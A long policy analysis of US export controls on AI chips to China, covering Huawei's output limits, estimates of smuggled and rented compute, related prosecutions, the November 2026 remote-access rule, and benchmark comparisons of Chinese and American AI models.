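The approved chips would probably be more useful in practice than either comparison suggests. Nvidia's software lets developers use more of a chip's theoretical speed. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. Developers can reduce that disadvantage with effort, so it may shrink as more of them work with Ascend chips.

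Epoch's estimates have wide margins of error, especially for smuggled memory, which Epoch infers from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls highly speculative. But even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, Huawei produces no more than 6% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

### Why Huawei cannot simply make more

Huawei has plenty of customers. It is short of the means to make more chips, for three connected reasons.

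**Chipmaking equipment.** US controls restrict sales to China of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, has to use older machines and print the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and costs more. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips. Epoch does not expect China to have its own advanced machines until after 2030.

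**Yield** is the share of manufactured chips that work. Defects fall more or less at random across a silicon wafer, so a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain one. Epoch gives an example in which 70% of smartphone chips measuring 137 square millimetres come out working. At the same defect rate, the yield for an 800-square-millimetre AI chip would be:

0.70^(800 ÷ 137) ≈ 12%

This helps to explain why Huawei built the newer Ascend 950 from smaller pieces of silicon than the 910C. The 910C has two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of about 400. At the defect rate in Epoch's example, that change would raise the yield of each piece from about 18% to 35%. Huawei gets more working chips from each wafer, but each chip has less room for computing circuits.

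**High-bandwidth memory** is the tightest limit in 2026. Huawei has relied partly on a stockpile of foreign memory. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks in late 2024, before US controls on it took effect, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce high-bandwidth memory in quantity, and Huawei responded by designing its 950PR chip to use a slower kind of memory.

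About 43% of Huawei's output in 2026, measured in H100-equivalents, depends on foreign memory. Some earlier Huawei chips also contained processors made by TSMC, which Huawei obtained by getting around US controls. Counting all these chips as "domestic" production therefore overstates how much China could keep making by itself.

SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 100,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Even so, Epoch estimates that Huawei could make only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it relied on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, while Nvidia could make nearly 100 million. Huawei could produce more by using slower memory in more of its chips, as it did with the 950PR, though its published plans do not include this.

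These limits come largely from controls on equipment and memory, which are separate from the licences for finished AI chips. The two kinds of control depend on each other. If SMIC and CXMT could make as many advanced parts as Huawei wanted, refusing to sell H200s would achieve much less. If Nvidia could sell freely to China, Huawei's output would matter little to Chinese developers.

### Shares of the world's compute

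Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to 10%, mainly because they count different things.

| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Chips by owner, without smuggled chips | over 70% for the five largest owners alone | just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, since 2022 | Chips by the country where they ended up | 72% | about 10% |

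The lower figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which divided total chip sales among the chips' owners using company accounts, analysts' estimates and evidence about large data centres. The five American owners are Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle. Some of their chips are in other countries, so this estimate does not measure how much compute is in the United States. For China, Epoch counted only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, leaving out smaller Chinese makers such as Cambricon.

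The newer estimate, from October 2026, uses customs records to track chips from Taiwan, where nearly all advanced AI chips go for packaging. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes how the estimate combines those records with data on domestic production, including the chips China makes for itself. The American share of new compute is growing, and it reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the estimate (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*).

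The same report puts China's share at about 18% by number of chips. If China has 18% of the chips but only 10% of the compute, its average AI chip is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere. One would expect this if Chinese companies mostly have access to Ascends and older or weakened Nvidia chips.

Smuggling accounts for most of the difference between 5% and 10%. Epoch puts Google's stock at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million at the end of 2025. Chinese companies' recorded 5% would then be about 1 million. Adding Epoch's low, middle and high estimates of smuggled chips gives:

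(1.0 + 0.29) ÷ 20 ≈ 6%

(1.0 + 0.66) ÷ 20 ≈ 8%

(1.0 + 1.6) ÷ 20 = 13%

A share of 8% to 10% is therefore a good central estimate, with a plausible range of about 6% to 13%. The real uncertainty is wider, because this range accounts only for uncertainty about smuggling, not for possible errors in the sales or customs data.

Counting known data centres is another method, but it works badly for China. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that Chinese totals based on verified systems are lower bounds, because the data cover only part of the country's computing infrastructure and much of the rest is hidden. Data on individual sites can still be informative. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

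These shares don't measure how much compute Chinese companies use. If a Chinese company rents American-owned chips in Malaysia, those chips count toward the American total in the first estimate and Malaysia's in the second.

Epoch's middle estimate of smuggling, 660,000 H100-equivalents, would be about a third of China's total, so China would have had about 2 million at the end of 2025. The 890,000 that BIS approved would have increased that stock by nearly 45%.

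### What would China have bought without controls?

The licence requests look like a natural measure of what China is missing. Dividing them up also shows that US licensing is not the only obstacle:

| Chips requested | Number | What kept them out |
|---|---|---|
| Not approved by 11 May 2026 | about 2.56 million | US licensing |
| Approved but apparently not delivered | about 790,000 | Beijing's limits on purchases, and Nvidia's decision to stop shipping |
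| Delivered, judging by Nvidia's revenue | about 89,000 | |

The first row suggests that licensing kept about 2.6 million H100-equivalents from China, more than twice what Chinese factories will make in 2026. But the figure is based on requests rather than orders, so it probably overstates the H200 sales that licensing prevented.

Requests can overlap. If a Chinese company wants 50,000 chips and two server makers each apply to supply them, the total rises by 100,000. BIS also returns some applications without a decision, and a seller who corrects and resubmits one may be counted twice. Buyers who expect BIS to approve only part of a request have a reason to ask for more than they want. In December 2025, for example, Nvidia asked to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent in a single application, nearly three times the total BIS approved for Tencent.

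Nvidia could not have delivered the 3.4 million requested chips quickly either. It had only ever sold roughly 2 million H200s worldwide. Its stock in late 2025 and its new production for China in early 2026 came to about 950,000, enough to cover the approvals but only a little over a quarter of the requests. BIS licences usually last four years, so some applicants may have been planning to spread deliveries over a long period.

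In another way, the requests are far too low. They cover only the H200 and MI325X, because companies knew that BIS would not license anything better. Without controls, Chinese companies would have ordered Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips, as American companies did. A million B300s, for example, would provide as much computing power as about 2.25 million H100s.

Nvidia's total output offers a way to estimate this without relying on the requests. Suppose that Chinese companies could buy anything and took a tenth or a fifth of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2026:

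10% × 23 million = 2.3 million

20% × 23 million = 4.6 million

The shares are assumptions, but 10% is a fairly cautious estimate for a country with several of the world's largest internet companies. Even with controls, China has ended up with about a tenth of the world's compute since 2022. Memory and packaging limit how many chips Nvidia can make, so most of these chips would have been diverted from customers elsewhere.

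On these assumptions, free sales would bring China roughly two to four times as much compute in a year as its own factories produce. US licensing may not account for all of that lost compute, because Beijing might have limited purchases anyway to protect Huawei. Chinese companies also recover some of the compute that licensing blocks by smuggling in Blackwell chips or renting them in Malaysia. If they could buy the chips legally, they would have no reason to smuggle them and less reason to rent them.

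## How much computing power gets round the controls?

Chinese companies get round the controls mainly by buying chips smuggled into China in breach of US export law and by renting chips in data centres abroad, which was largely legal until November 2026. Researchers have put more work into measuring the smuggling, but renting may supply just as much compute.

### How much is smuggled?

Smugglers generally rely on a company outside China that orders servers, tells the seller it will use them itself, and passes them to brokers who ship them to China. The trade is fairly open inside China because Chinese law does not forbid selling chips that are under US controls. Researchers can therefore estimate how many chips are smuggled by counting either those that go missing abroad or those on sale in China.

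CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers gave their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and listings for separate cards about 400. That implied about 100,000 H100s on sale in December 2024. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable, and sellers have a reason to exaggerate. For its main estimate, CNAS multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely volume of each and got about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024.

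Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), published in April, combines that method with a count from the other end. Epoch listed the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced the figure for chips that may never have reached China, and raised it for smuggling that nobody detected. A simplified version of the calculation, assuming that half the listed chips arrived and that a quarter of all smuggling came to light, is:

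282,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 564,000

This is close to Epoch's own diversion-based estimate of 530,000. The estimate falls to about 176,000 if the detection rate is 80% and rises to 1.4 million if it is 10%. Epoch based its middle value of 25% partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling.

| Estimate | Period | Middle estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
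|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The three estimates roughly agree, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure forward, and Epoch AI took much of its method for the Chinese side of its estimate from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller handles, the error probably affects all three.

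Epoch's total for smuggled computing power grew from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The number of chips rose by only about two-thirds, so much of the growth came from smugglers switching to Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips.

Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the largest US prosecution, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents. The difference may not all be smuggling, because two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as when goods pass through a third port and the importer records where they were made. But a gap this large, on a route that investigators already suspected, makes the lowest smuggling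 estimates harder to believe.

### The largest prosecutions

The biggest case concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer, a Californian company. In March 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against three men, including Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, alleging that they used false documents and complicated shipping routes to send servers with Nvidia chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the defendants sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company in Southeast Asia. The March indictment explicitly states how much reached China only for April and May 2025, when $510 million worth arrived, though Epoch AI reads other passages as implying that at least half of the $2.5 billion total did.

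Prosecutors say that the defendants set up dummy servers for inspectors to count after the real ones had left, and that Liaw pressed staff to "speed up their compliance review". Liaw has pleaded not guilty. A broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October, and the third man is a fugitive, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026). Super Micro, which is not a defendant, says that the alleged conduct broke its rules.

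Other American cases are far smaller. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes an order for 232 Super Micro servers worth $61.8 million, about a fortieth of the sum in the first case. Employees of the chip supplier, probably Nvidia, became suspicious, and the server maker put the order on hold and refunded the buyer's deposit. In another case, a plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. Fortune (2026) reports that law enforcement also stopped attempts to smuggle 50 H200s and ten supercomputers containing H100s.

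Taiwan has also begun prosecuting people over illegal server exports to China. In August 2026 it charged nine people, including one Nvidia employee and two from Super Micro, according to PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026).

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud computing company based in Singapore, was Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. It may also be the source of one of the largest leaks, but much of the evidence has not been tested in court.

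On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth man to the Super Micro case, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, who runs a Chinese electronics company. They allege that he financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers and arranged the servers' shipment to China. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) quotes the US attorney as saying that some of those customers had ties to the Chinese military. Shao is a fugitive. The new indictment describes Megaspeed as a company that "facilitates the diversion" of Nvidia technology, but its three defendants are all individuals. According to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026), this is apparently the first time US law enforcement has officially linked the company to smuggling. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia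 or Jensen Huang of direct involvement.

The figures for missing chips come from journalists. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia had counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI estimates that the missing 50,000 have as much computing power as about 111,000 H100s. Some may have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia had not visited, and Epoch's model allows for none having gone to China. But Bloomberg also reported that Chinese companies linked to Megaspeed and its former chief executive, Alice Huang, installed smuggled Nvidia chips at a site in Shanghai. It based this on filings with Chinese regulators, according to The Business Times' *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?* (2026).

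Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers, and it still stood by that statement a year later, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). It has since hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs (CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026)). A census that matched serial numbers to import records could largely settle where the 50,000 chips are.

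Nvidia's position has been less consistent. It said in November 2026 that investigators had "debunked" the claims a year earlier, yet it had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Huang, back as chief executive after a brief resignation, told senators in December that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed. But he also said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

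The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November, so the company now needs licences for US goods, and BIS will probably refuse to grant them. The listing required a finding of risk, which is much easier to establish than a crime. Singapore is investigating whether the company broke local law. It had earlier questioned and released Alice Huang, finding no basis for prosecution (AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026)).

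The December indictment also raises the possibility that Epoch counted some chips twice. Epoch had counted the Super Micro and Megaspeed chips separately because the two cases seemed to involve different companies and suppliers, but prosecutors now say that some of the Super Micro servers were for Megaspeed. If the Super Micro figure already includes all 111,000 of Megaspeed's missing H100-equivalents, the total of alleged diversions would fall from 282,000 to 171,000, and the simplified calculation above would give about 340,000 instead of 564,000. The real overlap may be much smaller.

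### Renting chips abroad

Megaspeed's acknowledged business was renting out compute. In January 2024 it agreed to rent capacity to a unit of Alibaba. Alibaba paid in June, and Megaspeed's subsidiaries began importing Nvidia chips to Malaysia and Indonesia. The Business Times notes that Washington had historically allowed such arrangements.

The rentals were legal because the controls applied to where a chip went and who owned it. A company with no Chinese headquarters or parent could import chips to Malaysia without a licence. A Chinese customer could then use them over the internet without changing their location or owner. The provider still had to check its customers against sanctions lists and avoid forbidden uses, such as weapons development. Alibaba could therefore rent an H100 in Malaysia even though it could not have bought the same chip.

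Evidence on the volume is thin. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that four American companies' chips added to the world's stock from 2022 to 2025. After subtracting chips sold to China, chips held by companies that offer no cloud service, and capacity set aside for leading American AI developers, it arrives at about 9 million available to rent. That is the size of the market, not the Chinese share of it. But Chinese customers would need only about 7% of it to match Epoch's middle estimate for smuggling:

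660,000 ÷ 9 million ≈ 7%

Megaspeed illustrates how much computing power a single provider could supply. If the 86,000 GPUs that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites were the same mix of models as the missing GPUs, they would amount to about 190,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly twice the compute in the H200s that Nvidia appears to have delivered to China under licence in 2026. There is no public figure for how many of the GPUs at Megaspeed's sites were used by Alibaba or other Chinese customers.

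Cloud companies know whom they bill, so the volume of rented computing power is easier to find out than the volume of smuggled chips. ChinaTalk argues that the government needs a "Know Your Customer" scheme, or something similar, to learn how Chinese companies use compute and get round the controls. Banks already follow similar rules. A cloud provider would have to establish who its customer really is, including who owns the company that signs the contract.

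### What the November 2026 rule changes

BIS's rule on remote access, published on 19 November 2026, closes much of this route. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to an overseas data centre that will supply a "significant volume" of compute to companies from China or another arms-embargoed country. If the data centre takes on such a customer later, its owner or operator must get the licence.

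The ceiling is 12 million TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

The limit is equivalent to about 95 servers with eight H200s each. A laboratory can still rent 16 chips without a licence, but a developer that wants 10,000 needs one. The limit allows fewer of the newer chips. The B300 has 3.54 times the H200's TPP, partly because of its 4-bit arithmetic, so about 214 of them reach the limit. At 8 bits, those 214 chips match only about 480 H100s.

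A limit of this kind works only if someone adds up what each customer rents from every provider. A company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers would have 7,000, and no single provider would necessarily know. The limit's effectiveness depends largely on whether BIS can see what a customer rents from different providers, and on the checks it now requires data centres to make into their customers' direct and indirect owners.

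Several features soften the rule:

- BIS will review applications case by case, without a presumption of denial. The rule could therefore stop most large rentals or very few of them, depending on how officials use it.
- Commercial recommender systems are exempt, and some of the companies with the largest ones, including ByteDance and Alibaba, also build leading AI models.
- Data centres that were already supplying Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, which runs to 17 February 2027. The stated penalty for missing the deadline is "future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a company that needs new chips every year, but much less so to one that has all the chips it wants.

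The rule's licence requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil targets smuggling more than renting. It would probably have covered the Southeast Asian front company in the Super Micro case, so an official would have seen the company's orders before the servers left. A company can lie on a licence application just as it can on an order form, but the application gives the government a chance to ask why an unknown company wants thousands of servers.

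The exclusion for American-owned buyers in those countries spares the big American cloud companies much paperwork and gives them an advantage over local rivals in Malaysia. It does not appear to exempt them from the separate control on renting to Chinese customers. The exclusion presumably exists because American companies have more to lose by breaking US law, though the charges against a co-founder of Super Micro suggest that this does not always deter the people who work for them.

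The rule applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it does not appear to cover chips that never leave the United States. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) also describes the rule in terms of data centres in third countries. It is too early to measure any effect, since existing services can continue until February.

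### Who enforces all this?

The Bureau of Industry and Security has to enforce these rules along with every other control on dual-use goods. Congress gave it about $191 million for fiscal 2025 to cover both licensing and enforcement. According to its annual report, the bureau processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, taking 62 days on average. AI chips accounted for a small fraction of them.

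Smugglers have far more money at stake than BIS has to spend. Epoch AI puts the resale price of smuggled chips at 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges. On $2.5 billion of servers, the mark-up would be $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion, or between 6 and 13 times BIS's annual budget. This comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because the FBI and the Justice Department also work on these cases, but it helps to explain why new smugglers keep appearing.

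The law firm Miller & Chevalier describes a renewed focus on enforcement at BIS, along with "significant personnel turnover" between the start of 2025 and mid-2026. Another sign of weakness is that the Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than BIS, wrote the remote-access rule, according to BIS's press release.

The Megaspeed case shows how slow enforcement can be. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. American and Singaporean officials inspected the company in June 2025, the same month that Nvidia stopped selling to it. The US government blacklisted Megaspeed 17 months later. Investigators may have had good reasons to wait, such as protecting a criminal case, but most of the 136,000 GPUs had probably arrived long before the government acted.

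### Are the controls futile, or just badly enforced?

Critics of the controls see smuggling as proof that they cannot work, while supporters respond by asking for more inspectors. Smuggling fits either view, so the choice between them depends on how much computing power gets through, what it costs, and whether enforcement could reduce the amount.

The price of smuggled chips is evidence that the controls are not futile. They would be futile only if leaked chips replaced most of what the controls keep out, at a price Chinese buyers barely notice. Chinese buyers pay a premium of 50–100% over the price elsewhere, so a given budget buys only half to two-thirds as many chips. If smuggling were easy and unlimited, competition between smugglers would push that premium down towards zero. The premium varies a lot. In two cases where Epoch AI lists both prices, the resale price was about 1.3 and 2.1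 times the original. Smuggled chips also tend to come without the maker's warranty and support.

Volume is harder to judge, because it has to be compared with what Chinese companies would have bought. At the end of 2025 the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents. China had about 1.3 million from legal imports and its own factories. Suppose that without controls it would have had 15% or 20% of the world total, which is 3 million or 4 million. Smuggling would then have filled this much of the gap:

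| Smuggled by the end of 2025 | If China would have had 3 million | If China would have had 4 million |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (low) | 17% | 11% |
| 660,000 (middle) | 39% | 24% |
| 1.6 million (high) | 94% | 59% |

The assumed shares are guesses, but they show that smuggled chips can make up a third of China's compute and still replace well under half of what the controls keep out. Smuggling makes the controls nearly futile only if the highest estimate is right and Chinese demand is fairly low.

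Renting could change that conclusion. If Chinese customers used 10% of the 9 million H100-equivalents available to rent, they would have gained another 900,000. Together with the middle estimate for smuggling, that would fill 58% of the larger gap and 92% of the smaller one. They would also have paid market rents, with no smuggler's premium. So the best argument that the controls were not working before November 2026 depends on renting, a legal activity that nobody has measured well. Rented compute is still less secure for China than owned compute, because the provider can cut it off.

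Weak enforcement does not explain the renting, which broke no rule and which more inspectors would not have stopped. Stricter enforcement would reduce smuggling only if catching one network did not simply send its buyers to another. There is some evidence that it would help. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for nearly 90% of the compute on Epoch's list of alleged diversions, and a few arrests could disrupt a trade that depends on a few suppliers with access to thousands of servers. But large schemes are also easier to detect. If three-quarters of smuggling goes unseen, as Epoch's middle assumption implies, the unseen part may come from many small sellers, who are much harder to stop.

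Tighter controls can also create more smuggling. While the United States blocked sales of the H20 between April and July 2025, smugglers sold more than $1 billion of AI chips in China, according to the Financial Times. Demand on the grey market seemed to fall after the block ended. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter when the block began. Even if every smuggled chip replaced an H20, smuggling would have made up for less than 25% of that amount, much too little to cancel the effect of the block.

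Prices over the next year should help show which side is right about smuggling. If the arrests and new licence requirements work, the premium in China should rise while the number of smuggled chips falls. If the premium holds steady and smuggling recovers, other networks have probably taken over. A falling premium would be harder to interpret, because it could mean smuggling has become easier or Chinese buyers have found enough chips elsewhere. Checking where chips are after they are sold would give a more direct answer.

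## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

Even with smuggled chips, China had only about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If chips matter as much as supporters of the controls believe, Chinese models should be worse than American ones or arrive later. On most tests from 2026, they are about four to eight months behind. It is harder to say how much of that lag the controls caused, because Chinese developers also differ from American ones in other ways.

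### How far behind are Chinese models?

Researchers often measure the gap between American and Chinese AI in months. They find the American model that a new Chinese model roughly matches and count the time between the two releases. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. Since 2023, American companies have made every leading model on that index, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14.

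The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests Chinese models for the US government. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then fitted a statistical model borrowed from exam design, which gives each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty:

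chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times better odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so their odds differ by a factor of:

10^((1,260 − 800) ÷ 400) ≈ 14

On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI's figure is more credible because two of its benchmarks used tasks that were not public, and it committed to its tests before seeing the results. Committing in advance matters because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard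 Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates", according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

Later Chinese models came closer to American ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a June model from the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), matched an American model from six months earlier. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). In July the Chinese startup Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 estimated its lag on two indexes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Moonshot followed it in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the subject of AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

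| Chinese model | Test | Comparable American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five domains (CAISI) | GPT-5, August 2025 | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Four domains (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cybersecurity (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | just under 7 months |
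| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch AI's index (scaling01) | Between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index (scaling01) | Estimated between two models | about 1.5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Attacks on three new simulated networks (AISI) | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | about 4 months |

Some of the apparent progress between April and June may come from a change in the tests. CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 on abstract reasoning, which had been a weakness of V4 Pro.

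The two estimates for Kimi K3 differ because the indexes measure different things. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gave 58% of the weight in its summer index to agent tasks and short coding problems, which scaling01 considers a guide to everyday usefulness. Epoch AI's index covers a wider range and accounts for how hard each benchmark is. K3 did badly on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, scoring below a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

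Kimi K3.1 Pro did even better on the everyday measure. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* ranks it fourth out of 215 models, with a score of 55. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it also beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But the model wrote 150 million tokens, or fragments of text, on the tests, compared with a median of 87 million. Long answers take more compute, which is a drawback for a company short of chips.

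Hacking skills improved very quickly between Kimi K3 and its successor. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 never took full control of its target in 41 attempts to exploit browser software, while the best American models succeeded in about 20. Three months later, K3's successor performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's three new networks, which had stronger defences than the older ones.

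#### Why the percentages look so small

News reports often give the gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage, which makes it sound tiny. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford University's AI Index, puts it at 2.7% in March 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3% by October.

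These numbers are not directly comparable. Even the two Stanford figures seem to come from different measures, with benchmark scores for 2023 and a leaderboard rating for 2026. The size of a gap in percentage points also depends on how hard the test is. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by an average of 2 points on three mathematics tests, where both models got nearly everything right. On three harder tests, which covered hacking, abstract reasoning and rewriting software in another programming language, it trailed by an average of 35 points.

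#### Has the gap grown or shrunk?

The controls began in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and none of these measures of the lag goes back that far. The lag in 2026 is much shorter than the 14-month maximum in Epoch AI's series, but not clearly shorter than its seven-month average.

The best evidence that the gap has narrowed is in cybersecurity. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models with published weights through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026. By December, the gap had "broadly held". *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used Epoch AI's broader index and found that the lag for such models grew slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in early 2026. Many of the best models with published weights are Chinese, but not all.

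The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, warned that the United States can no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. Its main example was a September model from Z.ai that could build complete software exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was five months older. Because five months is close to six, the example is better evidence that a lead of this length gives defenders little time to prepare than that the lead has collapsed.

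All these lags are measured from public release, so they probably understate the American lead. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its limited launch. American companies may have been using other strong models that nobody outside could test.

### What Chinese developers say about chips

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were. In November 2025 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the supply of AI chips would keep the company's spending on equipment that year below what it had planned. A month later, DeepSeek wrote in its technical report on V3.2 that the model knew less about the world than leading American models because DeepSeek had used less compute to train it.

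According to Bloomberg, Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that OpenAI and its rivals put huge amounts of compute into next-generation research, while serving customers used up most of Alibaba's. He thought Chinese companies had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. A company with less compute for research runs fewer experiments, so it finds fewer improvements and takes longer to learn which ideas fail.

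There are also visible signs of shortage:

- **Delayed training.** The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's.
- **Limits on service.** DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments from developers for a time in February 2025, citing a lack of server capacity. In January 2026, Z.ai cut daily sales of its coding subscription to a fifth of their previous level. When DeepSeek launched V4 Pro in April, it said that a shortage of high-end compute severely limited how many requests the model could handle.

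Chinese companies' limits on service are weak evidence by themselves that the controls are working, because American companies ration compute too. Anthropic, for instance, introduced weekly usage limits in August 2025. The delay of DeepSeek's model is stronger evidence, because a company with free access to Nvidia's chips would have had little reason to try training on Huawei's. But the Chinese government shares responsibility for that delay, because officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use domestic chips.

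### Do efficient methods make chip limits irrelevant?

DeepSeek is also the main example for people who think the controls have failed. In December 2024 it reported that the final training run for its V3 model had used 2,048 Nvidia H800s for 2.79 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $5.6 million. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which greatly reduces the computation needed. A month later, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that came close to the best American models.

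Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that a policy built around hardware will largely fail to slow China down, because developers can now improve AI through better algorithms, model designs and ways of running models. It accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute, but argues that those companies adapt.

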